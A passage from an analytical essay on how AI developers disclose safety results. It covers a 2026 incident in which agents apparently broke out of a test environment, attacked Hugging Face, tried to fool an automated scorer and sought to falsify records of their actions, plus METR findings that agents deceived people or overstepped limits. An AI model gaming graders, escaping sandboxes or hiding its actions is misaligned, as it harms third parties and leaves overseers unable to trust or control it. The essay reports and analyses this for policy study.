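The investigators also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that its models attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it into accepting answers they hadn't earned.

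OpenAI's own report was unflattering too. In July the company had said that its security team discovered the activity internally. According to the August report, OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, about a week after the attack and three days after Hugging Face had announced it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The July statement wasn't false, but it left out this timing, which would have embarrassed OpenAI most.

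Criticism had started to fade, but then it returned. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* said that writing more about the attack had begun to feel like piling on, until the investigators' findings changed that. (The column discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic.) Platformer also quotes a personal essay by one of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra. Her essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, said the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

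OpenAI also drew criticism for what it still withheld. Forlini noted that the company hadn't published the instructions it gave the agents and that its report was less technical than the one Hugging Face released in July. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the forum version of the investigators' report, accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation.

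So fuller disclosure probably did hurt OpenAI. Each new set of details, including a conference talk on 5 August, gave reporters another story, while Meta's brief statement gave them little to follow up. But saying less would also have been risky, because Hugging Face had logs of the attack and published its own analysis. If OpenAI had been vague, the public account would have come from the victim. Platformer also blamed the general pace of AI development as much as it blamed OpenAI, and it acknowledged that the company "was not required to make this level of detail public".

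OpenAI got some credit for the disclosure. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that "no lab has a robust solution" to these problems and that companies should act as if the attack had happened to them. It was generous of a rival's employee to treat the incident as a problem for the whole industry.

The investigators wrote in a footnote that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this concern had influenced some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. Still, a developer has some influence over a report if it can refuse future investigations, even if it never asks for softer findings.

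### Why the others followed

The best-supported explanation is that OpenAI's disclosure led others to search, and the searches found real problems. Anthropic says it started its review because of OpenAI's announcement, and that neither it nor Irregular had known about the open internet connection until then. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about the break-in at the real website. OpenAI's disclosure therefore probably led, through Anthropic and Irregular, to the discovery of another OpenAI case.

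This was also the clearest gain from the disclosures. The faulty environment had been exposing real companies since at least April, and Irregular has now fixed it. Victims that had not noticed the break-ins learned that they needed to repair their systems. All of this could have happened even if publishing had been as damaging for Anthropic as it was for OpenAI. AISI's case was separate because its own security monitoring detected the incident, though AISI has since begun to audit its past tests for similar behaviour.

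The searches also complicate the idea that developers wait for each other. A developer can only wait to publish a result it already has, and Anthropic says it didn't have this one until 24 July. It had the records, some since April, but hadn't examined them closely enough. OpenAI's disclosure seems to have given Anthropic a reason to look. If developers avoid bad numbers by not measuring, a reason to look matters as much as a reason to publish.

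The companies may instead have published because they expected to be found out. This explanation fits OpenAI well. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have counted on the incident staying secret. The explanation also fits Meta, since The Information had sources who knew about its case.

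It fits Anthropic less well. Nobody outside the company seems to have suspected anything when Anthropic began its review. By the time it published, Irregular and two victims knew and could have talked, but they knew only because Anthropic had investigated and then told them.

The remaining explanation is that OpenAI's disclosure made it easier for the others to publish. Anthropic published nine days after OpenAI and compared itself favourably with OpenAI, and Meta pointed to the earlier cases. Developers would behave this way in an assurance game. But the earlier disclosures may have affected only how Anthropic and Meta described their incidents, and both might have published anyway.

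Google's delay is the main evidence against this explanation. By the end of the first week of August, three rivals had admitted to break-ins from the same test environment. Google knew about its own case, which sounded milder than Anthropic's. If it had been waiting for publication to become less risky, it should have published then, but it took another six weeks. Google may have needed the time to investigate. It may also have thought, as Irregular later said, that its case added nothing new, in which case the earlier disclosures gave it a reason to stay silent.

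Anthropic had also urged other developers to review their records. Freedman and Hadfield argue that no independent institution would have uncovered the incidents if OpenAI or Anthropic had kept quiet. That is probably right about Anthropic's incidents but too strong about OpenAI's, because Hugging Face had caught the intrusion and law enforcement knew about it. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer that has announced no break-ins has checked its records.

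## Publishing together or through an outside evaluator

A developer that is afraid to publish first could publish at the same time as its rivals, or let an outsider publish results for all of them. AI companies have tried both since 2025. No law required this, so the companies had to agree to the terms of each arrangement, and most of those terms limit what readers learn.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

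In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Both companies relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, and both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI called the exercise a "first-of-its-kind joint evaluation".

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 behaved more worryingly, especially when users wanted help with something harmful. Models from both companies were somewhat sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear.

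OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other's AI Models* reported that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions above a user's but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions, the Claude models often declined to answer, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more things up. On tests of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions, the Claude models did very well or very badly depending on the test.

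Anthropic and OpenAI published their findings about each other's models on the same day, so neither had to go first, and each company's bad results appeared alongside its rival's. Readers could learn that Claude was easier to jailbreak than o3 and also that GPT-4.1 was too willing to help with misuse. Anthropic's finding that two of OpenAI's models were at least as well aligned as its own is also more believable than if OpenAI had said it. Each company had a reason to be tactful because the other was about to publish findings about it, but it is hard to know whether this affected what either wrote.

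The tests came too early to include GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI and Anthropic had released these models by the time the results came out, and could say that the new models were better. A developer loses little from a bad score for a model it is already replacing, and customers learn little from it. OpenAI also said that it didn't intend the results as a ranking.

The exercise depended on each company letting the other use its models. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude because OpenAI's staff had used Claude's coding tools in a way that Anthropic said broke its terms. Anthropic promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests, according to Cybernews' *Anthropic pulls the plug on OpenAI's access to Claude models*. Safety testing could continue during the commercial dispute only because Anthropic chose to make this exception.

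Anthropic had a technical reason to want more exchanges like this one. In a passage VentureBeat quoted, it said that test scenarios can be designed in so many ways that no single team can explore them all, so laboratories do better if they compare notes. The companies called the exercise a pilot. The later comparisons of rival models described in earlier sections came from one developer or from outsiders, such as Gray Swan with its tracker, not from a second exchange.

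### Promises that depend on a rival

Two companies can arrange a joint release over a few phone calls. When five or six are involved, each needs some assurance that the others will publish too. One option is for a developer to promise to publish if its rivals do.

In the assurance game described earlier, a developer gets 4 if both publish, 3 if only its rival does, −2 if it publishes alone and 0 if neither does. Developer A had to be more than two-thirds sure that B would publish before it would do so itself. Now suppose A promises to publish on a set date if B agrees to do the same. A gets 4 if B agrees and 0 if B refuses. Because A can no longer end up with −2, it can make the promise without any confidence in B. B likewise gets 4 by agreeing and 0 by refusing.

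In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets 2 if both publish, 3 if only its rival does and −3 if it publishes alone. A conditional promise to publish isn't believable here, because a developer would still gain 1 by breaking it. Sealed submission solves this by having both developers hand their results to a third party, which releases both or neither. A developer can then no longer get 3 by withholding its result. It gets 2 if both submit and 0 otherwise, so it submits. The third party has to check that each result comes from the agreed test, or a developer could submit a result from an easier test.

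Sealing also stops developers from seeing a rival's number before they decide whether to publish. In the earlier example of five developers, the first published a leak rate of 20%, and only rivals with lower rates followed. If all five had submitted their results before seeing any others, readers would also have learned about the rates of 30% and 40%.

But the developer with the 40% would probably not have submitted anything. Suppose joint publication is worth 3 to each of five developers, but the one with the worst result also loses 8. Once the developers know their results, that one expects a net loss of 5 and refuses to take part, so a deal that requires all five fails.

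They should therefore sign before they run the test. If each developer then has a one-in-five chance of coming last, signing is worth 3 − 8/5 = 1.4 on average, and all five sign. This works less well if developers already have a fair idea of where they stand, because one that puts its chance of coming last above three-eighths still refuses. The deal could take effect once four of the five have signed, so that one holdout can't block it. If the public knew which developers had been invited, it could at least see which one had refused.

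Both arrangements exist outside AI. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an agreement among American states about how to choose a president, takes effect only once its members hold a majority of the electoral votes. Callisto, an American nonprofit, keeps sealed records from people who have experienced sexual assault and puts two of them in touch only if they name the same person. Its users have much the same worry as a developer with a bad safety result, which is that the first to speak may be the only one who does.

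Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules, includes something a little like a conditional promise, though not about publishing results. The third version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it would like all developers to be required to do. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it is unclear how far Anthropic will follow the stricter rules if others don't, and that the company can change the policy at any time. In a conditional promise, Anthropic would name its rivals and commit to adopting the stricter rules when they do.

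### One report on four companies

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has come closer to sealed submission than anyone else described here. In February and March 2026, it studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and considerable non-public information. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. In May, METR published a single report on all four.

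METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. That finding rests partly on incidents that the companies had reported privately to METR. Without the joint report, a company would have had to announce such incidents by itself.

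METR describes the terms of the study frankly. Most of them made it easier for a company to say yes:

| Term | Why a company would want it | What it costs the reader |
|---|---|---|
| A private report for each company | The company learns about its own problems first | The fullest account of each company stays private |
| A right to redact or anonymise non-public information | Trade secrets stay secret, and a bad incident need not carry the company's name | Readers may not know whose incident it was, or that anything is missing |
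| A right to leave silently | The company can join before it knows how it will look | Companies with worse results may have left |
| No pointed comparisons | No company comes last | Readers can't tell which company is safer |

The right to leave silently probably did the most to get companies to join. Suppose a company sees a 30% chance that METR will find something very bad. The company gains 2 from taking part if METR doesn't, and loses 10 if the bad finding is published. If the company can't leave, the expected value of joining is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6, so it stays out. If it can leave without anyone knowing, the expected value is 1.4, so it joins. If it can leave but METR announces the departure, people assume the worst and the company loses 6. The expected value is then 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4, so it stays out.

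This leaves readers worse off because they see only the companies that stayed. METR names only the four, so an outsider can't tell whether a fifth took part and then left, or whether xAI, for example, was ever asked. This is the same problem as in Dye's model.

Anonymity instead shifts some of the blame onto companies that weren't responsible. Suppose an incident would do 8 units of harm to the company responsible if the report named it. If the report says only that it happened at one of the four companies, readers may suspect each equally. The harm to the responsible company then falls to 2 units, but the other three suffer 2 units each. Any of those three could clear itself by announcing that the incident wasn't its own, and once all three had done so, everyone would know which company was responsible. So anonymity lasts only while the innocent companies accept the suspicion, perhaps because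 they expect to need the same protection later.

METR also "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons" between companies. This removes both the penalty for having the worst result and the reward for having the best. A company that thinks it is well ahead of the others will want to publish its own comparison, and the arrangement doesn't seem to prevent that.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, a term that favoured readers. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only small changes to improve accuracy or add information. In earlier projects, companies could review some METR reports and decide whether to approve them. This time, each company could still control what METR revealed about it, but none could block a conclusion about the industry that it disliked.

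Less formal pressures mattered too. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it was fairly selective about which ones to contest. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't especially relevant. METR lists these omissions among the ways its need for good relations with the companies affected the work, though they may be ordinary caution. It stands by its conclusions, tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026, and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose.

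### What developers share only with each other

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs an arrangement through which its members share safety information with one another but not with the public, which avoids the disadvantage of publishing first. The members signed the voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

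The information must concern weaknesses in models or their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, or capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety or security purposes. For instance, they can use a rival's report of a jailbreak to strengthen their own filters, but not in advertising.

Reporting an attack privately to other developers helps with the volunteer's dilemma, because the developer that goes first loses much less when customers and journalists never see the report. Its rivals can also fix the same flaw before more attackers discover it. For a working attack, private reporting is probably better than publication.

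The public learns very little about what companies share under the agreement. The Forum describes the first year as promising and says sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but its account gives no failure rates and doesn't tie any flaw to a company. It therefore doesn't help customers choose a supplier or officials check a developer's claims.

The Forum argues that some of this secrecy is necessary because companies will share less if they fear a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit or a loss to competitors. It wants governments to avoid designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. This is a reasonable argument for sharing early warnings and near misses confidentially. It is weaker for a finished safety result, because a developer could publish the rate and still share the working details privately.

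Private sharing might even reduce publication. Some developers publish partly so that others can learn from their results, and they can now share those results through the Forum with the companies best placed to act on them, while avoiding bad headlines. But private sharing could also encourage publication, because a company has less to hide from rivals that already know its weaknesses.

Common benchmarks, by contrast, make comparisons public. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released one called AILuminate in December 2024. It sends each chatbot the same kinds of dangerous request, using prompts that the developers haven't seen, and assigns one of five grades, from poor to excellent, based on the share of unsafe replies. The grades are relative to reference systems, so each developer's result includes a comparison. But two models with quite different failure rates can get the same grade,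 and a test of single replies reveals little about an agent that works for hours with software tools. An evaluator needs much more access to study such an agent.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents that is similar to an employee's, usually in its offices. Inspectors already work this way in banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, set out four levels at which the public might hear about the findings:

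| Level of publication | What readers learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | A company that left METR's pilot silently |
| A statement that the review happened | That somebody looked | A system card that names a tester but gives no findings |
| A summary report | The main findings | The review of OpenAI's monitoring in summer 2026 |
| A detailed report | Findings, evidence and limits | The six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack |

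(The examples are not from the paper.)

The second level is useful because readers learn that findings exist. If a developer announces that evaluators spent three weeks in its offices and then publishes nothing, readers have good reason to suspect that the findings were bad, and the developer can no longer claim that nobody looked.

The review of OpenAI's monitoring illustrates the third level. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents, and they found several new weaknesses. The public got a broad summary of the 61-page report that OpenAI received. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards,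 but the evaluators haven't checked. For a security system, a short public summary seems right, because the full report might help someone get around it. Hiding the existence of redactions is harder to justify, since knowing about them would give an attacker almost no help.

Charnock and colleagues recommend the fourth level, with detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would have a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also say whether redactions affected the conclusions.

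### Autumn 2026 at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised "employee-like access" too. This sequence resembles an assurance game, in which each side is willing to cooperate if it expects the others to, though both companies were also under pressure after the summer's break-ins.

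The companies found it easier to promise evaluators access than to agree on what they could publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over publication, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, as reported in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Both companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

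Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo published its terms in some detail, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces them:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
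| Redactions | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings for being unfavourable |
| What the evaluator can say about redactions | It can dispute them publicly | It can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic can redact information such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask them to delay publication.

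The largest difference may be in how evaluators can use what employees tell them. Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that the company skipped a test. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and because Apollo can report a refusal, OpenAI can't use the rule to hide things unnoticed.

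Critics thought OpenAI had given less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That will deter the employees who have something awkward to report. OpenAI said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

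It would be unfair to compare every OpenAI assessor with METR at Anthropic, though, because Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the third. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

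### Two reviews of the same risk report

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report that autumn, both under terms older than those announced on 15 October. Anthropic used its redaction rights very differently in the two reviews, which makes them a good illustration of how such rights work in practice.

The first review came out on 20 October and covered the risk that Anthropic's models might act against its wishes when the stakes are high. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

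Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

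METR could tell readers whether the missing evidence was reassuring or worrying without revealing it. That is much better than saying nothing, because anyone who read only the public version would have been too optimistic. But readers can't judge how serious the examples were or whether METR weighed them correctly.

On 5 November METR published a review of the section on AI that speeds up AI research, and a separate study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the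 company's own early-warning threshold.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as before, though the figure might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so the public has to trust METR's judgment more than it should, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, which would make the risks worse.

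McCandlish may well be right about the danger, but the same redactions would suit a company that only wanted to protect its lead. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can tell how much was redacted for each reason. The narrower categories in METR's new agreement might prevent some redactions of this kind, unless Anthropic counts such evidence as a detail of model architecture.

Using an outside evaluator didn't spare Anthropic the headlines either. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, an Associated Press story, contrasted METR's finding with Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, and noted that the company was about to sell shares to the public. METR's estimate covered only Anthropic, so readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI or Google was speeding up just as much. The first company to let an evaluator measure something can therefore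 face much the same problem as the first to publish. Evaluators can in principle reduce this problem by doing the same work at other companies. METR had spent three weeks in March testing Anthropic's monitoring, and found weaknesses there too, before it did a similar exercise at OpenAI.

### Evaluators need access

KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*.

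But if OpenAI stopped admitting METR, no donor could buy METR more access to OpenAI's internal models, while OpenAI could invite another evaluator. A reader commented under METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." The companies also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that hopes for an invitation has a reason to be polite even before it signs an agreement.

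The companies can also influence a report without removing any of its conclusions. When investigators from METR and Redwood wrote up the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI removed non-public information and changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a Reuters story. The investigators said their main findings stayed the same, but most people will only see a headline based on the report's emphasis.

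METR has published harsh findings anyway, including its criticism of Anthropic's risk report in October. When Anthropic planned to revise its February risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, and explained the differences. A company that stopped giving METR access after a critical report would also attract attention, especially if it had publicly promised evaluators access. Smaller findings are probably most at risk of being left out, because an evaluator can drop them without changing its overall conclusion.

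One measure that companies discussed to protect trade secrets would bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, which would make comparisons harder. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the companies haven't applied this to whole organisations. If they apply it to individuals, no one person will see both companies' systems during the same period, and METR will have to compare them using only what its two teams are allowed to tell each other.

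More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators from retaliation by AI companies. An evaluator could negotiate some of these terms with each company, but a developer that dislikes them can pick a different evaluator or none, unless the law requires an audit.

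## What the law makes developers publish, and how it could protect those who report

If a law makes every developer publish the same kind of safety result, none of them has to decide whether to go first. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, both developers stay silent and get 0, but each would get 2 if both had to publish. The developer with the worst result still looks bad, but it can't stay silent while a more candid rival takes the criticism.

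Readers can compare developers if the law requires each one to publish a number from a fixed test. If the law requires only a summary, each developer can choose its own tests and wording. A confidential report may help officials, but customers can't see it. The laws passed so far require summaries and confidential reports, but not comparable numbers.

Under these laws, developers also publish at different times. The American laws tie publication to the release of each model, so a developer that releases in March publishes before a rival that releases in May. But the first developer can be confident that the rival will have to publish something too.

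### Four sets of rules

California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws for developers of "frontier" models (those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations). The strictest requirements apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

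| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the public gets | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where these are necessary to assess or reduce risk |
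| What only officials get | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | The same | The same | Full framework, full report on each model, incident reports |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
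| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Takes effect in January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | AI Act duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

(The three states also set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that put someone in imminent danger.)

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon. When the developer releases a model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators, which it can do in its system card. A smaller frontier developer only has to publish basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

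The legislature found that companies' voluntary reports were inconsistent, and it called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the law doesn't name a test or say how many tries a tester should allow. Two developers with identical systems could still report very different failure rates, as in the first section's example, as long as neither statement was materially misleading.

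SB 53 makes it a violation for developers to break their own frameworks, but this rewards vague commitments. A developer that commits to 100 tries per attack risks a fine if it stops at 50, while one that promises "appropriate testing" could probably stop at 50 without that risk.

SB 53 is stricter about redactions than some of the voluntary arrangements in the last section. A developer can remove trade secrets and security details, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

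New York copied most of this. Its original bill was tougher than the final law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists an outside review of each safety plan among the bill's main requirements, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the maximum fines were ten times as high. However, New York's regulator, the Department of Financial Services, has a power that California's lacks. It can adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department might use this power to require results in a standard form, though a developer could argue in court that the act doesn't allow this.

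Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A draft of California's law would have required them from 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer has to hire an auditor every year. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

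The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law, not whether its model is safe. An audit could expose a developer that described a bad assessment as a good one or ignored its own framework, but a developer that honestly ran an easy test would pass. Illinois also requires machine-readable summaries, which will make developers' results easier to collect but won't make results from different tests easier to compare.

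The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large. If publishing a bad number would cost a developer $20 million in sales, it would save money by withholding the number and paying the fine. But a lawsuit from a state attorney general would also bring bad publicity, so the deterrent is probably stronger than the fine alone.

EU officials receive much more information. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter sends the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, usually before release, explaining how it tested the model and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It normally has to use independent evaluators too, with exceptions such as for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. Officials may therefore be able to compare developers in some detail, but the public gets a summary at most.

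### What the federal government tests, and what it might override

The US government may already hold comparable results. Toner (2026) wrote in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, a July commentary, that the White House had in effect begun to require safety tests before companies widely release their leading models. The scheme is officially voluntary. A June executive order called for a framework giving the government access to models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

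The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about this framework. If officials run the same tests on every developer's model, they could publish all the results on the same day, so no developer would have to go first. Publishing them wouldn't be a radical step. OpenAI backed a bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, that would have given developers credit for a federal testing agreement only if the agreement let the government release information about its tests of publicly released models.

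The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules override some of them. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main attempts so far is an act of Congress, so California's law remains in force and the other two are due to start on schedule.

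Political pressure has been more effective. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent, then failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Congress has a clearer power to override state laws. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would have overridden state laws on AI development. The FRONTIER Act, the bill that would license outside organisations to check developers' safety work, would bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that one of the bill's sponsors, the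 Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and require more incident reporting.

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but President Trump can veto their bills, so Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain. A federal law that required every developer to run the same tests would help readers even if it replaced all three state laws, but removing the duties in those laws without replacing them would leave readers worse off.

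### Would the law have revealed the Hugging Face attack?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, Institute for Law and AI, 2026) examines whether the three state laws would have required OpenAI to disclose its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

The laws define a reportable incident identically, though only California's was in force at the time. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The break-in is not known to have injured anyone, so only the remaining category could apply. To fall into it, an incident has to meet three conditions:

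- The model used deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to provoke it.
- It showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the incident might meet each condition but doubted that it met all three. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The investigation published in August found that many had looked for ways to falsify records of what they did, so the case that they were deceptive is now stronger. The incident arguably met the second condition too, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

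The risk of catastrophe is harder to establish. The laws define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An attack that did limited damage to one company's systems is weak evidence that such an incident has become more likely, so a developer reluctant to report it could make a respectable legal argument for silence. One could reply that models able to escape a sandbox and break into a company might do much worse next time.

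California's legislators seem to have created part of this problem. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. The final law covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. Without that limit, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the law didn't apply.

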